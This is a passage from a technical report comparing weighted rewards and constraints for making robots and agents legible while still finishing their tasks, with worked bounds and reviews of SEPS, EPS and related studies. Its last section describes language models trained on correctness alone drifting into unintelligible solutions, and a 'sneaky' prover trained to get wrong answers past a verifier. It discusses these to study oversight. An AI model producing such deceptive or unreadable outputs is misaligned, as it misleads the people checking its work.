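The paper uses $\delta$ for the limit $\ell$. These values do not depend on the observer's belief, so a planner can solve the ordinary task first, remove the actions that lose too much, and then maximise legibility with the rest. The red car at the intersection could still accelerate to show that it will not yield. If the car in front slowed down, continuing at speed would lose much more than $\ell$ because of the likely crash, so the red car would have to brake.

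Small losses can add up. By definition, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. Adding the discounted losses over a whole run cancels all the intermediate values of $V^*$ and leaves

$$V^*(s_0)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right]\le\frac{\ell}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 0.1 per step guarantees a total loss of at most 10.

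This may not be enough to make the agent finish. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, $\gamma=0.99$ and steps carry no penalty. Waiting for one step loses 1% of the return still available, which is at most one point. A limit of $\ell=1$ therefore allows the agent to wait forever.

Hanni and colleagues compare their filter with a stricter one that Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib used to obtain a worst-case guarantee. The stricter filter replaces the required share $\delta$ with $1-(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. For $\delta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an action must preserve 99.9% of the best return instead of 90%. Hanni and colleagues point out that the stricter filter can remove policies that meet the overall bound, such as one that loses some return on a single gesture and then goes straight to the goal.

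### A limit on the whole path

Dragan and Srinivasa limit the cost of a complete movement. Their robot arm follows a trajectory $\xi$ that starts at a given position and ends at the true goal. It solves

$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{Legibility}[\xi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C[\xi]\le C_{\max}$$

where $C$ is the cost that the observer expects the robot to minimise. The fixed endpoint guarantees completion, as in classical planning, and the limit on $C$ keeps the movement reasonably efficient.

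Dragan and Srinivasa set the limit $C_{\max}$ mainly to keep the observer model realistic. In an example with two goals, the legibility score rises indefinitely as the path bends further away from the wrong goal. But people eventually stop reading such a path as a hint and start to suspect that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa call the set of paths below the limit a trust region, because they trust the legibility model only there. They propose testing people to find where further exaggeration makes the goal harder to recognise, and setting $C_{\max}$ at that point.

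In their example, $C$ is half the integral of the squared speed over a movement of fixed duration. If the duration is 1, a path's length is at most $\sqrt{2C_{\max}}$. Setting $C_{\max}$ to twice the value of $C$ for a straight reach therefore allows a path at most 41% longer than the straight one.

The algorithm starts with the lowest-cost path and repeatedly bends it to increase legibility. While the path's cost $C$ is below the limit $C_{\max}$, the algorithm follows the gradient of legibility alone. At the limit, it follows the gradient of legibility minus a multiple of $C$, and computes the multiple at each step so that the cost stays at $C_{\max}$.

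### When a minimum return guarantees completion

Classical planning and Dragan and Srinivasa's fixed endpoints guarantee completion directly. A minimum return does so only if unfinished runs cannot earn that much. Suppose that under any admissible policy, finished runs earn at most $M$ on average and unfinished runs at most $m$, with $M>m$. If the agent finishes with probability $p$, then

$$d_0\ \le\ J(\pi)\ \le\ pM+(1-p)m$$

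and rearranging gives

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{d_0-m}{M-m}$$

If $M=10$, $m=4$ and $d_0=9.4$, the agent finishes with a probability of at least $5.4/6=0.9$. The designer has allowed a loss of only 6% of the maximum return, but the agent may fail on up to one run in ten. If $d_0$ is 4 or less, the formula guarantees nothing, because an agent that never finishes might earn enough to meet the constraint.

At the lift, $M=6$ and $m=-2$, so a minimum return of 4 guarantees delivery with a probability of at least 0.75. Suppose the robot may choose by lottery at the start of each trip, and its observer score is the average over the outcomes. Under the best lottery, the robot holds the doors and delivers with probability 6/7 and waits otherwise, which gives an average task return of exactly 4. If the robot cannot randomise and all outcomes are certain, $p$ can only be 0 or 1, so any minimum above −2 guarantees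 delivery.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can earn a lot without finishing. In another of Hanni and colleagues' simulations, an agent has to leave a cave while avoiding a monster. Leaving is worth 100 points and each of two gold coins is worth 30, so an unfinished run can earn up to 60 points and a finished one up to 160. If the best policy earned the full 160, a minimum of 90% of that from the start would be 144 points, which guarantees only that the agent escapes with a probability of at least 0.84 (without discounting).

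Making the goal more valuable can strengthen the guarantee. In the example with $M=10$ and $m=4$, adding 90 points for finishing raises $M$ to 100. If the designer still allows a loss of 0.6 points, $d_0$ becomes 99.4 and the guaranteed probability rises from 0.9 to 0.994. If the designer instead keeps the minimum at 94% of the maximum, $d_0$ is 94 and the guaranteed probability rises only to about 0.94.

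SEP can guarantee more, because its bound applies in every state. Suppose there are finitely many states, the agent earns nothing unless it finishes, and it can reach the goal from any state it might enter. Every admissible policy then has a positive return from every state, so it always has some chance of finishing. Hence there are a number of steps $N$ and a probability $q>0$ such that, from any state, the agent finishes within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $q$. The probability that it has not finished after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-q)^k$, which shrinks to 0 as $k$ grows.

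The agent therefore finishes with probability 1, even if $\delta$ is only 0.01. If the same minimum applied only at the start, it might guarantee only a 0.01 probability of completion. Under SEP, $\delta$ determines how late the agent may be. With $\gamma=0.99$ and deterministic outcomes, the agent may arrive up to 458 steps later than necessary when $\delta=0.01$, and up to 10 steps later when $\delta=0.9$.

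## What have comparisons of weights and constraints found?

Very few experiments have run a weighted agent and a constrained agent on the same task. The most direct ones are in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, where Hanni and colleagues compare their constrained method, SEPS, with the weighted sum from *Explicable Policy Search* (EPS). The weighted agent usually completed the task, but less efficiently than the constrained agent. In one task it sometimes failed to reach the goal, though poor training explains this better than the weighted sum does.

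Hanni and colleagues first posted the paper in 2025, with three training runs per method in the simulations. A later version has eight. Both versions present the simulation results as learning curves, which plot average return over training, but don't give the final returns as numbers or count how often each agent reached the goal.

### A robot that wandered

The PointGoal task comes from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning. A robot has to reach a goal on a floor with hazardous areas and boxes. In the later version, it earns task reward for moving towards the goal and loses some for moving away. Entering a hazardous area adds to a separate safety cost. The simulated observer doesn't know about the hazards but thinks the boxes are fragile and expects the robot to avoid them.

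Hanni and colleagues trained four agents. They describe λ = 2 as the best weight for EPS.

| Agent | What it maximises | Route |
|---|---|---|
| AGT | Task reward | Shortest path, moving a box |
| HUM | Observer score | Avoids the boxes, enters hazards |
| EPS | Task reward + 2 × observer score | Avoids the boxes, enters hazards |
| SEPS | Observer score, with limits on task return and safety cost | Avoids both |

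Only SEPS had a safety limit, and the same limit would have given an EPS agent a reason to avoid the hazards too. The hazard results are therefore weak evidence on whether to weight the task or constrain it. Task return is more informative. The later version reports that EPS was unstable in learning the task and attributes this to the linear sum. According to the 2025 preprint, the EPS agent sometimes wandered without reaching the goal, which gave it a low task return and the highest safety cost of the four.

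So a weighted agent did fail to finish, but HUM's task return suggests that wandering was not the best policy under the weighted sum. In the later version, HUM had a high task return because the route the observer expects stays fairly close to the goal. A policy that is worse than another on both task return and observer score has a lower weighted sum at every positive weight, as waiting did once the observer knew that the lift worked. If HUM came close to the highest possible observer score, a robot that wanders and gets a lower task return than HUM has not found the best policy for its own objective. The paper does not make this argument about HUM. The two versions describe slightly different rewards, so the argument applies to the preprint only if HUM did well there too.

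Unstable training is still a drawback, since a designer has to use the policy that training produces. But better training might fix the instability without a constraint. In the later version, EPS also learned with Proximal Policy Optimization while SEPS used a different algorithm, which may account for part of the difference.

An occasional failure is easy to miss with only a few runs. If training fails one time in five, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and eight runs will all succeed about one time in six. One bad run out of three can also pull an average curve down a lot.

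### Two buttons on the way to the goal

The PointButton task allows a cleaner comparison. The robot must reach a goal without touching moving obstacles called gremlins, and can press two buttons on the way for extra reward. The observer expects it to press both. In the later version, Hanni and colleagues compare SEPS with two variants. One has no constraint on task return, and the other replaces that constraint with a weighted sum at λ = 3. All three have a safety limit and learn with Constrained Policy Optimization or an extension of it. SEPS must keep its task return at or above 0 and its safety cost at or below 2.5.

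The variant without a task constraint pressed both buttons and did poorly on the task. SEPS pressed only the nearer button and then went to the goal. The weighted agent also pressed only the nearer button, but it strayed from its path and had a lower task return. In an example from the preprint, it still reached the goal, but only after taking a longer path to the button and going around it.

This is roughly what a weight of 3 should produce. According to the paper, the observer's reward is the same as the task reward, except that it has no penalty for moving away from the goal. Let $B$ be the total reward for the buttons and the goal, and $P$ the total penalty for moving away. The weighted agent then maximises

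$$(B-P)+3B=4B-P$$

The penalty for detours counts only a quarter as much relative to the other rewards as it does in the original task. A lower λ would have made detours less attractive. The observer also rewards reaching the goal, so the weighted sum gives the agent little reason to avoid it. PointButton therefore tests efficiency, but it is a poor test of whether a weighted agent will abandon its task.

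Some of the straying may again come from training. A detour that presses no button and avoids no gremlin lowers $4B-P$, so the policy that maximizes the sum would leave it out. But the penalty is small compared with the other rewards, and a learning algorithm may be slow to respond to it.

The experiment also compares only one weight with one limit. Hanni and colleagues say that λ = 3 balanced the two rewards reasonably well, but they don't show results for other weights. A fairer test would vary both λ and the minimum task return, and compare observer scores at equal task return. In theory, the constraint should not improve observer scores in that comparison if agents can randomise and training finds the best policy, because the right weight makes the same compromise optimal.

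A better argument for the constraint is that it is easier to use. With a minimum of 0, the robot may stray as long as its expected task return is at least 0, and an engineer can decide in advance whether that is acceptable. Hanni and colleagues also cite the original experiments with Constrained Policy Optimization, where results depended heavily on the coefficient in a weighted sum of reward and safety cost.

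The constraint made the computation harder. Constrained Policy Optimization has an efficient solution for one constraint, but SEPS needs at least two. Hanni and colleagues tried a general-purpose solver, but it didn't produce solutions within a reasonable time, so they derived a formula for two constraints.

### A cup and a glass

Hanni and colleagues also had a UR5 robot arm help a person set a table. The robot's task was to put cups anywhere on the table, but the person expected them close to him, and a glass, represented by an empty plastic bottle, was in the way. The agent that maximised only task reward put the cup down next to the glass. The agent that followed only the person's expectations knocked the glass over.

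The weighted agent, which also had a safety limit, picked up the glass, moved it out of the way and put the cup near the person. SEPS pushed the glass gently aside and put the cup in the same area. Both completed the task. Hanni and colleagues judge the push more efficient because it takes fewer movements.

A weighted sum should also favour the push if both plans match the person's expectations equally well, because the push has a higher task return and so a higher total at every positive weight. Either the model of the person scored picking up the glass slightly higher, or the weighted agent failed to find the plan with the highest total. The paper doesn't give the scores that would settle this, so the experiment is best treated as a demonstration that both methods can run on a real arm.

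### The weighted sum at its best

Gong and Zhang had much better results with the weighted sum in their own experiments. Zhang also co-wrote *Explicable Policy Search*, *Safe Explicable Planning* and *Safe Explicable Policy Search*. One critic of the weighted method is therefore one of its developers, who had ample opportunity to use it well. But he and his colleagues designed the tests in which their newer method beat it, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

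Gong and Zhang compared the weighted agent with three others in their four mazes. One maximised task reward alone, and one learned only from the observer's expectations. The third used policy shaping, which trains a policy for each objective and multiplies the policies' action probabilities. The table gives average task returns over 100 trials.

| Maze | Weighted sum | Task reward only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
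|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pit beside the route | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| 2: pit between two routes | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| 3: ice, or sand that traps | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| 4: ice, or slow sand | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

In the third maze, policy shaping left the agent stuck. Gong and Zhang explain that if one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.5 for each. The combined policy is then equally likely to choose either action, even if one is disastrous. A weighted sum accounts for the size of the loss, which helped the agent choose the ice.

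The rewards also encouraged finishing. According to the supplement by Gong and Zhang, the agent earned reward for moves towards the goal and lost a point at every step, in addition to the 100 points for arriving. Standing still therefore lowered its score, so the maze results don't show what a weighted agent does when waiting carries little penalty.

In the third maze, the weighted agent had a higher task return than the agent trained on task reward alone, so the task-only agent must have fallen at least 2.3 points short of the best possible return. In the other three mazes, the weighted agent scored one or two points lower than the task-only agent. These losses are no larger than that shortfall, so the table doesn't show precisely how much task return is lost by weighting explicability.

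The explicability scores in the same paper are hard to interpret. Gong and Zhang define the score as a negative divergence, which cannot be above 0, but most of the averages they report are between 70 and 95. The reported scores probably include the task return, because the averages follow the returns closely. In the third maze, for example, the expectations-only agent has a return of −50.76 and an explicability score of −50.79.

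Subtracting the task return leaves a number that is zero or negative in all 16 cases, as a negative divergence should be. By this corrected measure, which is inferred from the published figures, the weighted agent is more explicable than the task-only agent in every maze, scoring about −0.7 against −4.9 in the first. But Gong and Zhang's claim that the weighted agent had the highest explicability in all four mazes would no longer hold, because the expectations-only agent scores −0.03 in both the third and fourth mazes, where the weighted agent scores −2.1 and −0.2.

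Their driving study is more useful in one respect, because real people judged the behaviour. Besides the two cars described earlier, it included one that had learned only from people's expectations. This third car braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front.

| Agent | Average rating out of 10 | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Expectations only | 5.9 | 9.6 |
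| Task reward only | 5.0 | 11.9 |

The weighted car gave up about 8% of the task return and had the best average rating. Gong and Zhang report a significant difference among the three cars' ratings (p = 0.037), but their test does not show which cars differ. It also treats the 33 ratings as independent, although each of the 11 people rated all three cars. Under the same assumption, the published standard deviations make the weighted car's 2.6-point lead over the task-only car fairly convincing. Its 1.7-point lead over the expectations-only car could be chance, since the standard error is about 1.

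Hanni and colleagues left a study with human participants for future work. In their simulations, the observer score comes from an assumed model of the user, so SEPS could score well and still confuse a real person.

### Weighted scores and human judgement

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested whether the formulas used to make robots legible agree with people. They compared ten formulas for scoring arm movements, taken from six papers. Researchers usually test such a formula by generating the path it scores highest and asking people to guess the robot's goal. Comparing every pair of the ten formulas this way would take 45 experiments.

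Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed a fixed set of paths by hand. In one set of videos, a real arm reached for one of three objects, and in another, a simulated arm reached for one of four cubes, filmed from three angles. They showed people part of each movement and recorded how many guessed the right object. Then they scored the same paths with all ten formulas and checked whether paths with better scores were also easier to read. How legible people found a movement depended on the viewing angle and on how much of it they had seen. Only one of the formulas takes the viewing angle into account.

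Eight of the ten formulas add a measure of legibility to a measure of performance, such as speed, smoothness or closeness to the target. A path can therefore score well even if people find it hard to read.

Such a sum can even rank paths in the opposite order to their legibility. Suppose three paths have legibility scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the more legible paths are longer, with performance penalties of 1, 2 and 3. With a weight of 1 on legibility, the totals are −0.5, −1.4 and −2.3, so the least legible path has the highest total. The totals rank the paths by legibility only if the weight is above 10.

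Some of the formulas were meant to account for efficient movement as well as legibility, so one that agrees poorly with people's guesses is not necessarily defective. Wallkotter and colleagues based the weights on values from the original papers, which had used other robots and tasks, and a weight that suits one arm may let the performance term dominate on another. They scored only finished paths, so their test provides no evidence on whether a weighted agent would reach its target.

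### Tighter and looser bounds

In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni and colleagues compared their constrained planner with brute-force search but not with a weighted agent, explaining that earlier methods did not handle two different models or a bound on task return. The results therefore can't show that a constraint works better than a weight, but they show how behaviour and computing time change with the bound $\delta$, the share of the best possible return that the agent has to keep.

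In the cliff worlds, the agent can safely walk along the edge, but the observer believes it might slip. The best route for the task follows the edge, while the observer expects the agent to stay as far from it as possible. The constrained agent took a route between the two. In the cave, the best policy for the task collects both coins while staying near the monster, but the observer expects the agent to keep away and take only one. With $\delta=0.90$, the constrained agent took a longer path that let it collect both coins while keeping a cautious distance from the monster.

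That path depended both on the bound and on how Hanni and colleagues chose among the 197 policies the search found in the Pareto set. They chose the one that kept the agent farthest from the monster on average. To make the search manageable, they had also grouped the cave's 2,116 states into 15 clusters and required the agent to take the same action in every state of a cluster.

A real MOVO robot brought a napkin to a person in every case, but changing the bound changed how it did so. The person expected the napkin beside her plate, and a vase restricted the movement of the robot's arm. The best policy for the task put the napkin next to the vase, away from her. With $\delta=0.85$, the robot moved its whole base closer to her and put the napkin by the plate. With $\delta=0.80$, it moved the vase out of the way first.

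Looser bounds made the exact search much slower, even in the cliff world, which has only 16 non-terminal states with four actions each.

| Bound $\delta$ | Policies evaluated | Time (minutes) | Policies in the Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 |
| 0.85 | about 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 |

Loosening the bound from 0.95 to 0.85 made the search almost 100 times slower, because far fewer policies break the looser bound, so the search can skip fewer. The greedy search took about 0.01 minutes at every bound and evaluated at most 19 policies. In a larger environment, a designer who wants to give the robot more freedom to be explicable may have to use the greedy search, which can miss a more explicable policy.

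## What can still go wrong under a constraint?

In the PointButton task, Hanni and colleagues required an average task return of at least 0. The robot gets task reward for pressing buttons as well as for reaching the goal, so a run can have a positive return without reaching the goal. Suppose each button is worth 5 points and the goal 10 (these numbers are invented, as are those in this section's other unsourced examples). A robot that presses one button and then stops scores 5, minus any penalty for moving away from the goal. Unless the reward also includes a time penalty, even a robot that never moves scores 0 and meets the limit.

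SEPS did reach the goal in that task, but probably not because of the limit on minimum return. The simulated observer also rewarded reaching the goal, so the robot had an incentive to go there whatever the limit was. If the observer had rewarded only pressing the buttons, the same limit would have allowed the robot to press both and stay where it was.

With these numbers an unfinished run can earn up to 10 points, so only a minimum above 10 excludes a robot that never finishes. The designer can limit unfinished runs more directly by scoring each run 1 if it ends without reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, then capping the average score at, say, 0.02. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) is stricter. Like the ranking by Kolobov and colleagues, it first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and only then minimises the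 average number of steps. Under either rule, buttons cannot make up for a missed goal.

### Meeting an average by failing sometimes

A robot that randomises can meet a minimum average task return while failing on some runs, as the 60–40 mixture of going directly and staying put did earlier. If the designer of that three-policy robot requires an average return of only 5, the best solution is to choose between those two policies with a coin toss. The robot then abandons the task half the time, and no single run has a return of 5.

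Ruling out randomised policies helps, but chance in the environment can have a similar effect to randomising. *Safe Explicable Planning* considers only deterministic policies, and Hanni and colleagues describe its bound as "ensuring it never chooses an unsafe behavior". They assume that unsafe behaviour has a low expected return, but their napkin robot example shows how much risk a bound on an average can still allow.

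The robot earns 10 points for putting the napkin anywhere on the table and loses 10 for tipping over the vase, and either event ends the run. Each time it tries to move the vase, it succeeds with probability 0.9, tips the vase over with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves it where it was. If it keeps trying, it tips the vase over in about 5.3% of runs and never delivers the napkin in those runs. The average return is still about 8.9 before discounting, well above the 8 points that $\delta=0.80$ requires. The robot did move the vase at that bound, which would have allowed it to tip the vase over in up to one run in ten.

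A designer could rule out the coin toss by requiring every run to earn some minimum, but this requirement is often impossible to satisfy. The napkin robot's ordinary actions fail one time in ten, so it will fail five times in a row once in 100,000 attempts, and no policy can guarantee that it finishes within a fixed number of steps.

A limit on the probability of failure is more practical. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study a robot that explores unknown terrain and must be able to get back. In one example, an unseen square has five possible heights, one of which would block the way back if the robot moved east, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. The robot has much more to discover to the east, but it does not go there if it must be certain of returning. It does go if the required probability of returning is low enough. For an agent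 meant to be legible, the equivalent rule would allow a gesture only if the agent could still reach its goal afterwards with the required probability.

The agent may have an incentive to use up whatever failure probability the designer allows. Suppose 2% of deliveries fail unavoidably, the limit is 5%, and staying put gets a better observer score than attempting the delivery. The best policy then abandons enough deliveries to bring the total failure rate to 5%. Ranking completion strictly above the observer score, as Kolobov and colleagues do, removes this incentive.

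### Checking each action

Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that SEPS limits the safety cost only in expectation, and they name shielding as future work. A shield is a program that checks each action just before the agent takes it and substitutes another if the action could break a rule.

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) applies this idea while a neural network is still learning. It uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe, and replaces any unsafe action the network proposes with a safe one. If the model is accurate with probability $1-\delta_M$, the agent is safe at step $i$ with probability at least $(1-\delta_M)^i$. For $\delta_M=0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

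An ordinary safety shield would not ensure that the parcel gets upstairs, because waiting by the lift is safe at every step. A shield for completion needs a deadline. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and the outcome of every action is certain. Before each action, the shield calculates how many steps the shortest route would take from the state the action leads to. If too few steps would remain for that route, the shield makes the robot take the shortest route from its current state immediately. Until then, the robot can wait, gesture or take a detour. The robot delivers the parcel in every run, however high the observer score for waiting.

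If the lift can break down, starting late is riskier, and the shield has to compare probabilities of arriving in time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a similar switch for learning agents, which follow their new policy but fall back to a known safe one when necessary. For the delivery robot, the fallback could be the policy that ignores the observer.

### Small losses at every step

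Miura and Zilberstein limit how much task return an agent may lose with each action. In one of their examples, a stochastic blocks world, every action has a reward of −1. The agent has to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it may be spelling RAMS. The most legible policy starts by stacking R on A, which makes RAMS harder to spell.

Suppose the agent can also wait, again for a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Waiting leaves the blocks as they were, so each wait loses exactly 1 point. A limit of $\ell=1$ therefore allows the agent to wait at every step, so its total loss has no bound.

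A limit below 1 makes the agent finish. An action is admissible if

$$V^*(s)-\bigl(-1+\mathbb E[V^*(s')]\bigr)\le\ell$$

which rearranges to

$$\mathbb E[V^*(s')]\ \ge\ V^*(s)+(1-\ell)$$

On average, each step reduces the remaining cost to the goal by at least $1-\ell$, so the agent finishes in at most $|V^*(s_0)|/(1-\ell)$ steps on average. For $\ell=0.5$, this bound is twice the minimum.

This remedy can be too strict. If all outcomes are certain, every action loses a whole number of points, so a limit below 1 allows only shortest plans. The designer therefore has to choose between allowing no detours and allowing an unlimited number.

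With discounting, waiting can be admissible even at limits below 1. Suppose the goal is $n$ moves away and outcomes are certain, so that $V^*=-(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting for one step loses

$$V^*-(-1+\gamma V^*)=1+(1-\gamma)V^*=\gamma^n$$

If the limit is $\ell=\gamma^n$, the agent can wait forever. Its total loss is then exactly $\ell/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum derived earlier, so that bound cannot be improved in general. At $\gamma=0.99$ and 14 moves from the goal, a limit of 0.87 is enough to let the agent wait forever, with a total loss of about 87 points. At 100 moves, a limit of 0.37 is enough.

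*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) filters actions in a similar way, keeping those within $\varepsilon$ of the best on one cost before minimising the next. To apply this to an observer score, a designer would need an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the loss from stalling in any state the agent might visit.

Another remedy is to give the agent a budget of points it can lose over the whole run. The planner records how many points the agent has lost so far and allows only optimal actions once the budget is gone. In an undiscounted blocks world with deterministic outcomes and a budget of 4, the agent can make a gesture that loses 3 points, but it cannot wait forever. The record can take five values, from 0 to 4, so the planner has up to five times as many states to consider.

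### A share of the best return

The bound in *Safe Explicable Planning* works only where the best possible return is positive, but Hanni and colleagues state no condition on its sign. In a state where the best return is negative, their filter removes every action, including the best one, and the search returns no policy. In their simulations, the search found admissible policies, so the best return cannot have been negative in any state it checked. But in the blocks world of Miura and Zilberstein, where every action has a reward of −1, the same bound would reject every policy unless the designer added a reward for finishing.

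Adding such a reward also changes how much return the agent may give up. With 100 points for reaching the goal, a best return of −10 rises to 90. At $\delta=0.8$ the minimum allowed return is then 72, so the agent can lose 18 points. With 1,000 points for reaching the goal, it can lose 198, even though the route and the penalty for each step are the same.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a fixed allowance instead. A policy qualifies if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one:

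$$\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

If the best return is −10 and $\varepsilon=2$, the agent has to achieve at least −12, which is possible. The designer can also read $\varepsilon$ as the amount of task return the agent may give up.

A fixed allowance is less suitable than a share of the best return as a bound for every state. If standing still has no penalty and the allowance is 2, the agent may give up wherever the best remaining return is 2 or less, which a bound set as a share of the best return does not allow. If each step has a penalty and there is no discounting, the fixed allowance is safe, because never finishing loses more than any allowance.

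### When no policy qualifies

Two reasonable limits can conflict. Suppose a robot must reach its goal and keep its safety cost at or below 2.5, but every route to the goal adds 3. No policy satisfies both limits, so the recovery step in SEPS, which moves the policy towards satisfying the limits it has broken, cannot fully succeed. If it corrects one violation at a time, it may alternate between a policy that reaches the goal and one that stays within the safety limit. The designer has to decide beforehand which limit to relax, or have the robot stop and ask for help.

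A fixed minimum return can also become impossible to meet when circumstances change. In the lift example, a minimum of 4 is reasonable while the lift works, but no policy can earn 4 if the lift breaks down. A bound set relative to the best achievable return adapts to this, but only if the agent knows that the lift is broken.

Caution during learning can have the same effect. An agent with little data may be unable to show that any policy meets the limits, even though many do. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) handles this by running a known safe policy until the agent has enough data for the cautious version of the problem to have a solution. The paper also bounds how many episodes this takes.

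*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) studies classical planning in which the agent starts without a description of its actions. The method learns a cautious description from observations, and any plan it finds is guaranteed to reach the goal. But it may find no plan when one exists, because the agent has not yet observed enough to rely on the actions it needs.

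### Errors in learning and in the agent's model

Even if a suitable policy exists, the agent may not find it, and Hanni and colleagues list search failures among the limitations of SEPS. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to estimate its task return from a limited number of runs. Suppose success earns 10 points, failure earns 0, and the minimum average is 9. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time averages 8.5, which is too low. But in a batch of 20 runs, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least 18 times and so appearing to meet the minimum. Requiring a higher average in training reduces this risk, but a large margin may leave no policy that qualifies.

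*Safe Explicable Planning*, by Hanni and colleagues, assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its environment and a model of what the person believes. In some cases, such as the cave, it groups states to shorten the search. The paper says its guarantees still hold if all the states in a group call for the same action, and it leaves the case where this is only roughly true to future work.

The agent checks any of these constraints against its model of the environment, so an error in that model can undermine them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes how an agent can find behaviour that does well in its model but poorly in reality. The paper calls a model safe if it does not reverse the true ranking of policies. For discounted problems, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of this condition is guaranteed to hold.

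Enforcing a minimum return requires accurate estimates of return, not just a correct ranking of policies. If a model overestimates every policy's return by 3 points, it still ranks them correctly, but a policy that earns only 1 will pass a minimum of 4. The constrained agent is also likely to choose a policy close to the minimum, since it gives up task return whenever that improves the observer score. Even a small overestimate can then put the true return below the minimum.

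### The case for keeping a weight

That kind of error does not affect a weighted sum, because adding 3 points to every total does not change which policy is best. Maximizing a weighted sum also always yields a policy if there are finitely many policies and all their scores are finite, so the robot still has a policy to follow when two limits would have conflicted.

A weight is also better than a constraint at handling policies that fall just short of the required return. Suppose one policy has $J=5$ and $E=1$, and another has $J=4.9$ and $E=9$. A minimum return of 5 excludes the second policy, even though it is much easier to understand and barely worse at the task. Any weight on $E$ above 0.0125 selects it.

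A constrained agent can also make the opposite mistake and give up a lot of task return for a tiny gain in observer score. If one policy has $J=10$ and $E=5$, another has $J=5$ and $E=5.1$, and both meet the constraint, the agent chooses the second because task return above the minimum doesn't count in its objective. A weighted agent would choose it only if the weight on $E$ were above 50.

These are good reasons to use a weight for speed, energy and other things that people are willing to trade. But optimizing a weighted sum may produce a policy that leaves the parcel downstairs, and the designer gets no warning of this from the calculation. When a constrained problem has no solution, the designer at least learns that something is wrong. If a return of 4.9 is acceptable, the minimum of 5 was too high, and an engineer can discover this by solving the problem for several minimums and comparing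 the observer scores. This difficulty doesn't arise with completion, because the parcel either arrives or does not.

A designer can also combine the two methods by requiring the highest achievable probability of completion and using the weighted sum to choose among the policies that achieve it. With finitely many states and actions, at least one policy always meets this requirement. In the three-policy example, the requirement rules out staying at the start. Any weight above 4/3 then selects the detour, which no weight could select without the requirement. A badly chosen weight can still make the robot take the wrong route, but the robot will reach its goal.

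## Does the same trade-off appear when language models are trained to be readable?

A language model completes a maths problem if its final answer is correct. Developers often also want a person or a weaker model to be able to follow the solution. The simplest way to train for both is to add a readability reward to the reward for a correct answer. As with the robots, a gain in readability can then make up for a loss in correctness.

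For language models, legibility means how easily a reader can check whether a solution is right, rather than how clearly a robot's movement reveals its goal. A language model also can't stall forever, because every response ends, so it fails by giving a wrong answer. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward in recent attempts, without computing the best policy. The model can therefore learn to pursue an easy reward even when the policy that maximizes the sum of the two terms would be a good one.

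### A readable wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and readability earns up to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and any calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own. In the second column of results, readability earns points only if the answer is correct.

| Response | Plain sum | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, always wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard to read, right 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
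| Readable, right 30% of the time | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Under the plain sum, the readable wrong answer scores higher than the hard-to-read attempt, as it would whenever that attempt succeeds less than half the time. This is the same exchange-rate inequality, and it affects the hardest problems first. A readable attempt with some chance of success would score higher than either option, so the model abandons the problem only if it has no such attempt.

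The conditional reward makes the wrong answer worthless, but it still allows some loss of accuracy. A readable attempt beats the hard-to-read one if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time. In general, let $p$ be the highest success rate the model could reach and $b$ the largest readability bonus. The best policy earns at least $p$ in total and at most $1+b$ per correct answer, so its success rate is at least

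$$\frac{p}{1+b}$$

With $b=0.5$, it keeps at least two-thirds of the attainable accuracy. The plain sum guarantees an accuracy of only $p-b$, which is no guarantee when $p$ is 0.4 because the bound is negative.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it began to solve each question in several ways, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution made more errors, nearly twice as many according to OpenAI.

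Their remedy was a game between a large model (the prover) and a much smaller one (the verifier). In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the "sneaky" prover had to write incorrect solutions that it would accept. They then trained the next round's verifier on both kinds of solutions.

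Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average for the batch. The helpful prover's reward was

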